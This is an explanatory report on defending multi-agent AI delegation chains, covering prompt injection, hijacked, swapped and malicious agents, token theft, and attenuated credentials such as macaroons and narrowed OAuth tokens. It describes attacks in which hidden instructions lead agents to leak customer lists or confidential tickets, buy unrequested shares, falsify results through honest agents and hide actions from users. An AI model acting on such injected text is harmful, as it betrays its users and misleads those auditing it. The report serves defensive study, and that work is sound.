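# Limiting and attributing the actions of compromised AI agents in delegation chains

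## Delegation chains, permissions and compromised agents

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, which let it take actions such as reading files, querying databases, sending mail or moving money. Agents also pass parts of a task to other agents, along with some of the permission to act. A delegation chain is the route that the task and permission take from a user to a first agent, on to further agents and finally to a tool. Each step in the chain is a handoff.

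An agent in a delegation chain is compromised when it serves somebody other than the person it is supposed to serve. It may use permissions it received for one job to do a different one. The logs may show a valid credential and a familiar name, and the people who read them may blame the wrong party. A defense therefore has to limit what a compromised agent can do and also attribute what it did, which means establishing which party caused an action and on whose authority. A measure that helps with one of these problems may do little for the other.

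### How an agent acts and why it delegates

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it descriptions of a set of tools, each with a name and the parameters it takes. The model then writes a structured request, such as one to open a file. An ordinary program around the model executes the request and adds the result to the model's context, which is the text the model works from, and the cycle repeats. As Muruaga points out in *Bounded Agents* (2026), the sequence of calls emerges from the context rather than being fixed in advance, and the context includes documents, tool results and messages from other agents, any of which an outsider may have written.

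The model only proposes a tool call, and other software carries it out. Software outside the model, called an enforcement point, can therefore check every tool call and allow or refuse it before it runs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, focuses on this step. It argues that a model's output should count as a request for permission, never as permission.

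Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, an engineering account from June 2025, gives the usual reasons for splitting a task among several agents. An orchestrator (the agent that divides the task) starts several sub-agents, which search at the same time, each with its own context and possibly its own tools, and return condensed findings. On the company's internal research evaluation, a Claude Opus 4 orchestrator with Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents beat a single Opus 4 by 90.2%, but multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many tokens as a chat. Each sub-agent received an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and the boundaries of its task. These boundaries were only instructions in a prompt, so they can't restrain a sub-agent that an attacker controls.

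Some chains have no orchestrator. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which each agent does the part of a task it can do and forwards the rest to an agent it chooses. Different organisations may run the agents, and no single party sees the whole route.

### Who is calling, and what the caller may do

Authentication establishes who is calling, while authorization decides whether that caller may take a specific action. A mail server can correctly verify that a request came from Ana's assistant, but this check doesn't show whether Ana wanted the message sent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) makes a corresponding distinction between identity binding, which establishes who acts for whom, and delegation, which limits the authority each agent receives.

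A principal is any party in the chain, human or machine, whose authority can be stated, limited and recorded. Its scope is the set of actions it may take and the resources and kinds of data it may use. In practice, scope usually travels as a credential, very often a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it. The scopes on such tokens tend to be coarse. Surapani and colleagues give the example of "email.send", a permission under OAuth, the common standard for letting one application act on a user's account. It allows sending mail but doesn't specify the recipient, the task or the agents in between. Context is also lost at each handoff. The orchestrator summarises Ana's request, the sub-agent gets part of the summary, and the tool at the end receives a valid credential without the reason it was issued.

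The tools and credentials a sub-agent receives depend heavily on defaults. In Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, sub-agents inherit the main conversation's tools, minus a list of exclusions. A developer who defines a sub-agent in code and leaves out the list of tools gives it every tool available to sub-agents, according to Anthropic's reference for that setting. The built-in agent for searching code cannot write or edit files, but someone has to choose such limits for a custom sub-agent. A tool list is not quite the same as a credential. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) describes common practice for credentials as one broad bearer token that the first agent receives and passes on unchanged. Dantuluri and Sundi examined the defaults of three agent frameworks and of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, and found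 none that narrowed authority at a handoff. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product for this problem, but their account of inheritance fits the documentation from Anthropic, which has no stake in VotalAI.

### The confused deputy

The classic account of how borrowed authority goes wrong is Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler (a program that translates code) was kept in a directory named SYSX, and users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in (SYSX)STAT, so Tymshare's staff gave it a licence to write to any file in its home directory. That directory also held the billing records, (SYSX)BILL. One user learned the name of the billing file and supplied it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had the licence,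 the operating system allowed the write, and the billing records were lost.

Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler can't refuse every file outside the user's own directory, because users have good reasons to name such files. It can't refuse everything in SYSX either, since some users have legitimate access there. A special check for (SYSX)BILL would protect one sensitive file and leave the others exposed. The code for debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong when somebody else granted the licence. Hardy says the compiler "serves two masters". It held authority from the user who ran it and from its licence, but could not specify which one it was using for which file. The engineers added a command for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities.

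This kind of authority is ambient. When a program names an object, the system checks the program's standing permissions, regardless of where the name came from. Hardy's alternative is the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and authorises its use. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give. More generally, a request should carry the specific authority it uses.

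Surapani and colleagues think the diagnosis transfers almost entirely to agents, because an agent holds its operator's credentials, acts for a user and reads text from strangers, all in one context. They regard capabilities as a structural cure, but they found no agent framework that enforces capability discipline from end to end, and they note that a capability as wide as "the email API" still grants too much. A further difficulty is that a language model chooses which capability to use at run time, and the text it has just read can sway that choice, whereas in Hardy's repaired compiler the programmer has fixed in the code which capability goes with which output.

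### Prompt injection and three kinds of compromise

Prompt injection is an attack on applications that combine a developer's instructions and untrusted content in one prompt and rely on the model to keep them apart. In the indirect form, the attacker only has to plant text in something an agent will later read, such as a web page, an email or a CV with a hidden line telling the model to approve the candidate. The attacker needs no direct access to the system.

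The CV example comes from David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this by making the database treat form input as data, whatever it contains. David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix, because a model receives instructions and data as one run of text from which it predicts the next token. David C therefore concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and that designers should treat a model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and limit what it can do.

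Developers train models to resist injected instructions, and Surapani and colleagues accept that this lowers the rate of successful attacks. But they argue that an attacker can retry, so a failure rate of a few percent, tolerable when the worst outcome is a poor answer, is too high when the action is irreversible. Muruaga adds that an agent with no way to send anything out cannot leak a document, whatever anyone injects into its context.

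Injection is one way an agent can end up serving the wrong party. The result is a *hijacked* agent, which still passes an identity check because its program, model and credentials are all genuine. *AI Identity* (2026) states that a credential can prove which model is running and that a trusted operator issued it, but not that the agent is carrying out its principal's intent.

A *swapped* agent is a different program or model running in place of the one that received the authority. *ACLE-MCP* (2026) describes this as workload substitution, in which someone replaces the running process, its software image or its configuration after a system has granted authorization. Presenting a copy of another agent's credential has much the same effect, and *AI Identity* warns that this can happen at any handoff. Comparing what is running now with what the system approved can reveal the swap.

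An agent can also be *malicious from the start*, for example if an attacker built it and registered it in a shared pool. Nothing about it changes, so that comparison does not detect it. Laws and colleagues include both malicious and hijacked agents in their attacker model, and they allow a malicious agent to adapt its behaviour to the situation.

### Signatures, hashes and hash chains

Working out afterwards what happened requires records that nobody can alter undetected. The two main cryptographic tools for this are digital signatures and hash functions. To sign a message, the signer uses a private key to compute a short value from it. Anyone can check this value with the matching public key, which the signer publishes, but nobody can produce it without the private key. If the message changes, the check fails. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, and there is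 no practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. If each log entry contains the hash of the previous entry, the log is a hash chain, and altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that belong to different organisations, uses both tools. Each entry holds the agent's identity, the type of action, its parameters and the previous entry's hash, and the agent signs the whole entry with its key.

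Neither tool shows whether an entry is true, because a hijacked agent can sign false statements with a genuine key. Anyone who holds all the signing keys can also alter an entry and rebuild the chain from there, which is a good reason for *InterSAGE*'s option of periodically lodging a hash with a public timestamping service.

### Ana's sales file

Suppose Ana asks an orchestrator to summarise one sales file and email the summary to a colleague, Ben. The orchestrator gives the file to a reading agent and the finished summary to a mailing agent. Somebody has hidden instructions in the file for any agent that reads it to send the company's customer list to an outside address. The orchestrator holds a token for Ana's whole account, which gives it access to all her files and her mailbox and lets it email anyone.

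| Agent | What its part requires | What it holds if it inherits the orchestrator's token |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Authority to read the one file and send one message to Ben, so that it can pass each on | Ana's whole account (this is the token it started with) |
| Reading agent | Read the one file | Every other file, including the customer list, and the power to send mail |
| Mailing agent | Send one message to Ben | Mail to any address, and all the files it could attach |

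With the inherited token, the reading agent can carry out every instruction in the hidden lines by itself. It opens the customer list and mails it out, and the mail server records a properly authenticated message from Ana. (Surapani and colleagues describe a very similar attack, with invoices in an inbox and a sub-agent that handles payments.) If each agent holds only the permissions listed in the middle column, the customer list is not leaked. But the reading agent can still return a summary with false figures, and the mailing agent will send it to Ben, without either agent exceeding its permissions.

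People working on compromised agents disagree about which safeguards to rely on. Dantuluri and Sundi want every handoff to issue a credential no broader than the one before it (attenuation), so that an agent cannot exceed the authority it was given even if an attacker fully controls its output. Muruaga wants an enforcement point to judge each call against the session's history and the declared task, because an agent may be allowed both to read a confidential file and to send external email, and could leak data by combining the two. Laws and colleagues want agents to sign a record of every step and chain the records into an execution trace that an auditor can examine afterwards, because limits on authority do not show whether an agent did its work faithfully.

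The proposals overlap a good deal. Dantuluri and Sundi also require a tamper-evident log, and Muruaga also narrows scope at each handoff. They disagree about how far each layer can be relied on. Can a compromised agent falsify the record of who delegated what to whom? If somebody swaps the mailing agent halfway through, will anyone notice, and can anyone withdraw its authority in time? Can investigators use the logs to tell a breach from an ordinary bug, when either might have caused a wrong figure in Ben's summary? Who is responsible for a message sent from Ana's account?

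## What a compromised agent can do beyond its task

A hijacked reading agent that inherits the token for Ana's whole account can mail out her customer list by itself. This is probably the simplest way for a compromised agent to do damage, but some other routes work even when nobody has granted too much authority. Dantuluri and Sundi sort the routes into four threats. In their model, the attacker fully controls what any agent's model writes, and can also watch network traffic and copy credentials. The attacker can't break cryptography or take over the software that issues and checks permissions.

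### Four routes, starting from Ana's file

A compromised agent can misuse authority that it legitimately holds, as Hardy's compiler did. Suppose the sales file has a tab listing the sales team's commissions, which Ben shouldn't see. The reading agent has permission to read the whole file because it needs to summarise it. If it follows a hidden instruction to include the commissions in the summary, the mailing agent will send them to Ben, and every call will fall within the permissions that Ana gave. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft from an industry group that works on identity standards, describes the problem this way: "The authority is valid. The action is not." The draft also covers agents that hold several grants at once. For example, a mailing agent that works for both Ana and the finance department could attach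 a finance file to Ana's message, although neither agreed to that combination.

An attacker can also steal a token and use it from somewhere else, which is called replay. Suppose the mail tool writes every request to a debugging log, including the token, and someone copies the log. Nothing ties the token to the mail tool, so this person can open Ana's files from another computer until the token expires or someone revokes it. In 2025, attackers similarly used tokens stolen from Salesloft Drift, a sales chat product, to get into its customers' systems. Training the model doesn't help once a token is stolen, because the attacker doesn't need any model to misbehave.

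In privilege escalation, an agent gains permissions that its task doesn't need. For example, the reading agent starts with access to one file, reads the hidden lines and asks for permission to send mail, supposedly to deliver the summary. It might also call the mail tool without asking, to see whether the call goes through. If the only check is a model's judgement that the request sounds reasonable, the attacker can write text to persuade that model too.

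If the reading agent has inherited the token for Ana's whole account, it doesn't need to escalate its privileges. Dantuluri and Sundi count this as a separate threat, in which the credential's scope determines how much damage the agent can do.

### What the frameworks provide by default

Dantuluri and Sundi built a baseline system in which one broad token passes unchanged from agent to agent and each agent decides by its own reasoning what it may do. All four attacks succeeded. Because they built the baseline without protections, this result is informative only to the extent that real software resembles it. They therefore examined LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three widely used frameworks for building agents, along with the authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

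They executed an attack only on LangGraph. They ran a real workflow in which a script took the place of the hijacked agent, and checked whether the tool ran. Using a script is reasonable here because they wanted to know what happens after a hijacking, not how easily one occurs. For CrewAI and AutoGen they inspected the code that runs tools, and for MCP they read the July 2026 revision of the specification.

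One evaluation scored agent frameworks against eight requirements, including tracing every permission back to a human's grant, narrowing permissions at each handoff, tying a token to the program that received it, and making authorization decisions outside the model. By default, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight. In these frameworks, a hijacked agent's out-of-scope tool call runs unless the developer has added a check.

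MCP did somewhat better. Its rules tie each token to one server, so someone who steals a mail server token can't use it on the file server, but may still be able to replay it to the mail server. The server also validates tokens outside the client's model, and the underlying OAuth standard supports short-lived tokens and revocation. But MCP has no rule that narrows authority when one agent delegates to another, and no record that links those delegations.

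Dantuluri and Sundi have a commercial interest in this result, since VotalAI's product supplies the controls they found missing, and they wrote the eight requirements themselves. None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system, so a low score mostly means that the developer has to build or buy one. But the central finding has some independent support from an audit they cite, in which Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit and found that none of them checks each call's actual arguments against the caller's permissions by default.

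Deployed systems can also fall short of the specification. Dantuluri and Sundi cite Zhou and colleagues (2026), who found that more than 40% of 7,973 live MCP servers offered tools without authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

### One malicious agent in a team of four

Permissions limit which files and tools an agent can reach. Laws and colleagues measured how much harm an agent can do just by talking to other agents. In their setup, a malicious agent can send any message to a user or another agent, ignore a task, or delay it. It can't forge messages from others or collude with a second malicious agent.

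Laws and colleagues ran their attacks on AgentNet, an existing system that works without an orchestrator. The tasks came from HiddenBench, a benchmark that splits the facts needed for each task among the agents, so that no agent can solve it alone. Each team of four agents trained on 20 tasks, then attempted 20 new ones five times each. The researchers picked the malicious agent at random in every trial. They tested two models, the proprietary gpt-6.1-sol and the smaller Qwen3.8-27B, which has downloadable weights. Without an attacker, the gpt-6.1-sol teams answered correctly in 91% of trials and the Qwen teams in 38%.

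The table gives the share of these correct answers that each attack spoiled, counting only runs in which the task reached the malicious agent.

| What the malicious agent does | gpt-6.1-sol | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the user a wrong answer itself (direct falsification) | 100% | 100% |
| Gets an honest agent to give the wrong answer (delegated falsification) | 86% | 91% |
| Passes a false partial result to the next agent (intermediate falsification) | 46% | 86% |
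| Rewrites the user's task | 100% | 100% |
| Alters the list of completed work | 43% | 56% |

These percentages count only runs in which the malicious agent took part. With gpt-6.1-sol, the task reached that agent in roughly 70% of runs, so direct falsification spoiled about 70% of all the answers that would have been right. Each Qwen percentage is based on only about 19 to 25 runs, because just 38 Qwen runs were correct to begin with and the malicious agent took part in between half and two thirds of those.

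The 100% for direct falsification is nearly true by definition, because an agent that gives the final answer can give a wrong one. Delegated falsification is more troubling. The malicious agent tells an honest agent to return the false answer, and the honest agent usually does, though it sometimes notices the problem and answers correctly. The number of handoffs stays about normal, whereas direct falsification noticeably shortens the chain. Anyone who looks for the agent that gave the user the wrong answer will find an honest one. In Ana's case, the reading agent could tell the mailing agent that the sales team had corrected the figures. The mailing agent would then send Ben the false numbers under its own name, using the permission it was supposed to use.

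Intermediate falsification works only if later agents build on the false result, and gpt-6.1-sol teams often recovered from it. The HiddenBench benchmark may also favour the attacker, because it gives each agent facts that the others lack, so agents have to accept claims they can't check. The rates might well be lower in a system where a second agent could open the sales file and compare the numbers.

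Other attacks make the task more expensive but leave the answer mostly intact. A malicious agent can pad the task with long, useless text that every later agent has to read. With gpt-6.1-sol, this multiplied input tokens by 7.7, while accuracy fell only from 91% to 84%. Input tokens rose by a factor of 1.5 with Qwen, because its smaller context window forced Laws and colleagues to use less padding. When the malicious agent appointed itself coordinator and told the other agents to route their work through it, the number of handoffs rose about twelvefold with gpt-6.1-sol.

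The malicious agent could also ask another agent for its memory of past tasks. Measured by text overlap, gpt-6.1-sol agents revealed 94% of the past tasks they had retrieved as relevant to the current one, and Qwen agents revealed 55%. The retrieved tasks may be a small part of an agent's memory. The stronger model, gpt-6.1-sol, leaked more because Qwen declined the request more often. Yet gpt-6.1-sol revealed only 1% of its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), which Laws and colleagues attribute to training against that kind of disclosure. That training evidently didn't carry over to requests for past tasks.

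The thirteen attacks that Laws and colleagues present all work through ordinary messages between agents, so a check on tool calls would block little. Their proposed remedy is a signed record of every step.

### Agents that recruit or mislead other agents

Security researchers have produced similar effects with commercial software. The Hacker News (2025) reported an attack on Now Assist, the AI agents in ServiceNow's platform for managing support tickets and other business records. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, had found that the agents could recruit one another, and AppOmni published his account.

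Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents for an administrator. One could read and categorise support tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. Costello then created a low-privilege user who could file tickets but not read other people's. This user filed a ticket whose description told any agent reading it to copy the text of a confidential ticket into this one, and to find another agent that could if it couldn't do so itself.

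When the administrator had the first agent work on the ticket, that agent brought in the second one, which copied the confidential text into the ticket. Both agents acted as the administrator, because Now Assist agents normally run with the privileges of whoever starts the conversation. The low-privileged user then opened the ticket and read the text. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role and to send data out by email.

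The attack relied on default settings that grouped agents published to the same channel into one team and let them discover each other. ServiceNow confirmed that this behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. Costello told reporters that "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior". AppOmni recommends putting powerful agents in separate teams and having a person approve their actions. It also sells a tool that monitors agents for this kind of attack.

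Limiting each agent's own tools didn't help here. The agent that read the malicious ticket had no tool for changing records, but it could ask an agent that had one. Its reach therefore included that of every agent it could recruit. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's draft uses the term "shadow delegate" for a helper that an authorised agent brings in without the user's permission. The helper may stay within the first agent's authority, as the two Now Assist agents stayed within the administrator's, and the log may then show only authorised activity.

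In October 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack that begins with a malicious agent instead of a malicious document. The attack uses Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents from different organisations exchange messages. A user asks a financial assistant for market news, and the assistant passes the request to an outside research agent. Before answering, the research agent sends the assistant its own messages in the same session, a technique Unit 42 calls agent session smuggling.

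In one demonstration, the research agent asked a series of harmless-looking clarifying questions, and the financial assistant gradually disclosed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In another, the research agent slipped in extra instructions, and the financial assistant bought 10 shares that the user hadn't asked for. The research agent had no access to the trading tool, but the financial assistant did, and it made the purchase with its own valid permission. It then delivered the news summary as usual, which is all a typical chat interface would have shown the user.

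Unit 42 says the protocol isn't at fault, because any system in which agents trust each other over a long conversation has the same weakness. It also says it hasn't seen the attack in the wild. Both cases are limited as evidence because each comes from a company that sells protection against such attacks, and neither measures how often the attack works. Still, they show that an attack can work, and that removing permissions from the compromised agent isn't enough if another agent will act on its messages.

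### Can training make hijacking rare?

Developers might reply that most of this trouble starts when a model obeys text it should have ignored, and that they can train models not to. There is good evidence that training helps. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one large public test, a competition run by the security company Gray Swan in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, concealed this from the user in its reply. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

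Participants could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which tool call they had to cause, so they had an easier job than most real attackers. But they couldn't adapt over several turns, as Unit 42's research agent did.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that by autumn, attacks carried over from the competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

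Web agents seem to show the same trend. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) combines 18 ordinary tasks with 35 injection templates and counts an attack as successful if the agent clicks a planted button or link. The click takes the agent to a site where the attacker controls everything it reads next. The attacks succeeded 25% of the time on average across six models, with rates of 13% for GPT-5 and 43% for DeepSeek-R1. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) tried ten similar templates on the newer GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and recorded no successes. The two studies used different websites and templates, so the drop to zero doesn't measure improvement on the original test.

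These figures depend heavily on the setting and on how many times the attacker tries. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%.

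Surapani and colleagues point out that attackers can retry. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At the competition's lowest attack success rate, 0.5%, 200 attempts would give an attacker about a 63% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, and the formula can greatly overestimate the risk. At 17.8% per attempt, it predicts near certainty long before the 200th attempt, well above the measured 78.6%. Presumably some scenarios resist everything the attacker has. Still, Dziemian and colleagues found that successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

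Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the newest measurements in November 2026. They used AI agents to search for working injections in 100 scenarios. When Gemini 4 Argon both wrote the attacks and defended against them, the defender withstood the first 150 tries in 87% of scenarios, but the full budget of 320 tries in only 66%. Three models with downloadable weights, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each withstood the full budget in 1% of scenarios.

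Resistance also depended on the attacker. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 tries in every scenario when the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the attacks. Its score was 100% against that attacker and 87% against the stronger one, so a score measured with current attackers may not hold against next year's.

Two features of the test probably make the danger look greater than it would be for Ana. Kurakin and colleagues turned off Google's safeguards outside the model, and they chose harmless goals, such as logging someone's blood pressure in the middle of a tutoring booking. A model might follow a stray instruction like that but still refuse to mail out a customer list. Kurakin and colleagues respond that an attacker can cause harm by combining steps that look harmless. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine, but together they amount to ransomware. They conclude that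 defences shouldn't rely on hardening the model alone.

Delegation chains strengthen that conclusion because an attacker can target whichever agent is easiest to fool, even if the others are very resistant. If different organisations run the agents, Ana may not know which models they use. Training also doesn't help against an agent that an attacker built or swapped in, because the attacker doesn't need to trick it.

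Dantuluri and Sundi therefore assume that the agent is fully compromised. "Security that depends on the model not being hijacked is not security", they write. They judge a system by whether it still limits the damage when an attacker dictates every word of an agent's output, so they don't need to predict how often the model will fail. They don't claim that hijacking is common, or that filters and training are useless.

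If no model may decide what an agent is permitted to do, someone has to state in advance what each agent's part of the task requires, in terms that ordinary software can check. This is easy when the task involves one file and one message to Ben, but much harder for an open-ended research task, where even the orchestrator can't predict at the start which sources its sub-agents will need.

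## The case for narrowing permissions at every handoff

If a model decides what it may access, whoever controls the model's output also controls that decision. Dantuluri and Sundi therefore require that even a fully hijacked agent stay within the authority delegated to it, and that a credential stolen from that agent not work from any other program.

Such a limit also holds for an agent that an attacker swapped in or built, and better attacks won't weaken it, because the check never consults the model. It could also have stopped Costello's attack on ServiceNow, in which one agent recruited another that could change records. If the second agent could act only on authority passed down from the first, it would have been unable to change them. (This works only if the recruited agent has no standing permissions. The financial assistant in Unit 42's demonstration had its own permission to trade,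 so narrowing the research agent's permissions wouldn't have stopped the share purchase.)

Narrow permissions also help a little with attribution. If the customer list leaks and the reading agent never held a credential for it, investigators can probably rule that agent out, provided every route to the list passes through an enforcement point.

### From Ana's grant to a tool call

Let S(0) be the set of actions in Ana's original grant, and S(i) the set an agent holds after the i-th handoff. Attenuation requires S(i) ⊆ S(i−1) at every handoff, so nobody further down the chain can hold anything outside S(0). For Ana's task, it works like this:

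1. Ana signs in and approves the task. A server that the file and mail tools trust gives the orchestrator a token for S(0), which covers reading one file and emailing Ben.
2. When the orchestrator hands over part of the task, the sub-agent receives a new token derived from the orchestrator's. The reading agent's token covers the file, and the mailing agent's covers mail to Ben.
3. Each token contains the public key of the program that may use it, or a fingerprint of that key. The program signs every request with the matching private key, so a copied token is useless to anyone who lacks the key.
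4. Each token expires within minutes, and never later than the token it derives from.
5. An enforcement point receives every tool call. It checks the signatures, the expiry time and the caller's key, and then whether this particular call falls within the token's scope. No model takes part.

An enforcement point can apply the subset rule by rejecting any token that is wider than its parent. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, uses an intersection instead. An agent's effective authority after n handoffs is S(0) ∩ S(1) ∩ … ∩ S(n), counting only permissions that haven't expired. If a hijacked agent adds the customer list to S(2), it still can't access the list, because S(1) doesn't contain it. Asor (2026), in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, applies the same idea to token requests. A new token receives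 only the permissions that are in both the request and the parent token. If hidden instructions make an agent request Ana's whole mailbox, the new token still covers only the part that the parent token allows.

The subset rule allows S(i) to equal S(i−1), so an orchestrator can comply while copying its entire authority into every sub-agent's token. Attenuation guarantees only that authority doesn't grow, and someone still has to choose to reduce it.

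Step 3, called sender binding, protects against token theft but not against hijacking, because a hijacked agent's own program still signs its requests. In Niyikiza (2026), *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, the signed proof covers the token's identifier, the tool's name, the exact arguments and the time. Someone who intercepts a proof can therefore only repeat the same call, and only for about a minute with the recommended clock tolerance. Even that is too long for an irreversible action such as sending mail, so Niyikiza requires the enforcement point to remember the proofs it has accepted and refuse repeats.

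### Restrictions that a holder can add but not remove

The cryptography for narrowing permissions at each handoff predates AI agents. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a credential that any holder can restrict further without contacting the service that issued it. Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a message into a short tag. Nobody can compute the tag without the key, and the tag doesn't reveal the key.

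Suppose Ana's file server has a secret key K. It picks a random number n and gives the orchestrator n and a tag t0, which together allow full access to Ana's files. The orchestrator then adds two restrictions, which Birgisson and colleagues call caveats:

```
t0 = HMAC(K,  n)
t1 = HMAC(t0, "file = q3-sales.xlsx")
t2 = HMAC(t1, "operation = read")
```

Each tag is the key for the next. The orchestrator gives the reading agent n, t2 and the text of both caveats, but keeps t0 and t1 to itself. When the reading agent makes a request, the file server recomputes the three tags in order from K and compares the last with t2. If they match, it checks that the request satisfies both caveats.

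The reading agent can use t2 as a key to add a third caveat. To remove "operation = read", it would need t1, the key that produced t2, and it can't compute t1 from t2. If it deletes only the caveat's text, the file server's recomputation ends at t1, which doesn't match t2, so the server refuses the request.

A caveat can also require fresh proof from another service, such as proof that Ana is still logged in or that an auditing service has approved the request. But a macaroon is still a bearer credential, so a thief who copies it can use it wherever its caveats allow, unless a caveat ties it to a particular device or user. Another drawback, which Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge, is that only the target service can verify a macaroon. Anyone else would need K, and anyone with K can issue new macaroons.

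Biscuit, a later token format, removes the second drawback by using digital signatures. A Biscuit consists of blocks, and the signature on each block covers its contents and the public key for the next block. To add a restriction, a holder signs a new block with the private key that came with the token, then replaces that key with a new one for the next holder. Removing or editing a block breaks the chain of signatures. Anyone with the issuer's public key can check the whole token but can't use that key to make new ones. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, lists a progress review for Biscuit in July 2026, so the format is still actively maintained.

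### Why recording the chain doesn't narrow it

Most companies that already use OAuth would probably start with *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), its standard for trading one token for another. A program sends the authorization server a token that represents the user and, optionally, one that represents the program that will act. It can also specify the service and scope it wants. The server replies with a new token.

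The new token can express impersonation, in which case the receiving service can't distinguish the agent from Ana. It can also express delegation, in which case it names both. After two handoffs, the mailing agent's token for Ana's office software might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://office.example.com",
  "exp": 1796466600,
  "sub": "ana@example.com",
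  "scope": "files.read mail.send",
  "act": {
    "sub": "mailing-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
  }
}
```

The top-level "sub" field identifies Ana, whose authority the token carries. The outer "act" field identifies the agent acting now, and the one nested inside it identifies the previous agent. Each further exchange can add another layer.

This history is complete and correct, but the mailing agent can open every one of Ana's files because "files.read" remains in its scope. Jones and colleagues specify that a service deciding on access must consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor, and that earlier actors are "informational only". The nested fields identify the earlier actors but don't list their permissions, so the office software can't compare the mailing agent's scope with the orchestrator's even if its developers want it to.

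A well-configured authorization server can issue a narrower token at each exchange. The standard lets a program ask for less, but the server's policy determines what it gets. The old token stays valid after the exchange, and revoking it doesn't generally revoke the new one. A request that names several services asks for every listed scope at every one of them, so an agent that requests "read" and "send" for both the file server and the mail server is also asking for permission to read Ana's mail.

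Some newer proposals for agents also concentrate on recording who is acting for whom. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) uses "act" to identify the agent and "sub" to identify the principal, and makes this information available to downstream services. This helps with attribution, but a token can name both correctly and still give the agent far too much authority.

### Ana's task in narrowed tokens

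Niyikiza's format contains the permissions themselves, down to the arguments of each tool call. The three tokens for Ana's task would look roughly like this, with clock times in place of timestamps and descriptions in place of keys and hashes.

```
Orchestrator
{
  "jti": "token-0",
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "iat": "10:00",  "exp": "10:30",
  "del_depth": 0,  "del_max_depth": 1,
  "cnf": "orchestrator's public key",
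  "tools": {
    "read_file": { "path": "exactly /sales/q3-sales.xlsx" },
    "send_mail": { "to": "exactly ben@example.com",
                   "subject": "any",  "body": "any" }
  }
}

Reading agent
{
  "jti": "token-1",
  "iss": "fingerprint of orchestrator's public key",
  "iat": "10:01",  "exp": "10:06",
  "del_depth": 1,  "del_max_depth": 1,
  "par_hash": "hash of token-0",
  "cnf": "reading agent's public key",
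  "tools": {
    "read_file": { "path": "exactly /sales/q3-sales.xlsx" }
  }
}

Mailing agent
{
  "jti": "token-2",
  "iss": "fingerprint of orchestrator's public key",
  "iat": "10:05",  "exp": "10:15",
  "del_depth": 1,  "del_max_depth": 1,
  "par_hash": "hash of token-0",
  "cnf": "mailing agent's public key",
  "tools": {
    "send_mail": { "to": "exactly ben@example.com",
                   "subject": "any",  "body": "any" }
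  }
}
```

The authorization server signs the first token, and the orchestrator signs the other two with its own key. The "cnf" field holds the key for sender binding. The "par_hash" field ties each sub-agent's token to this parent, so nobody can present it as part of a different task. Both sub-agents are at the maximum depth, so neither can delegate further.

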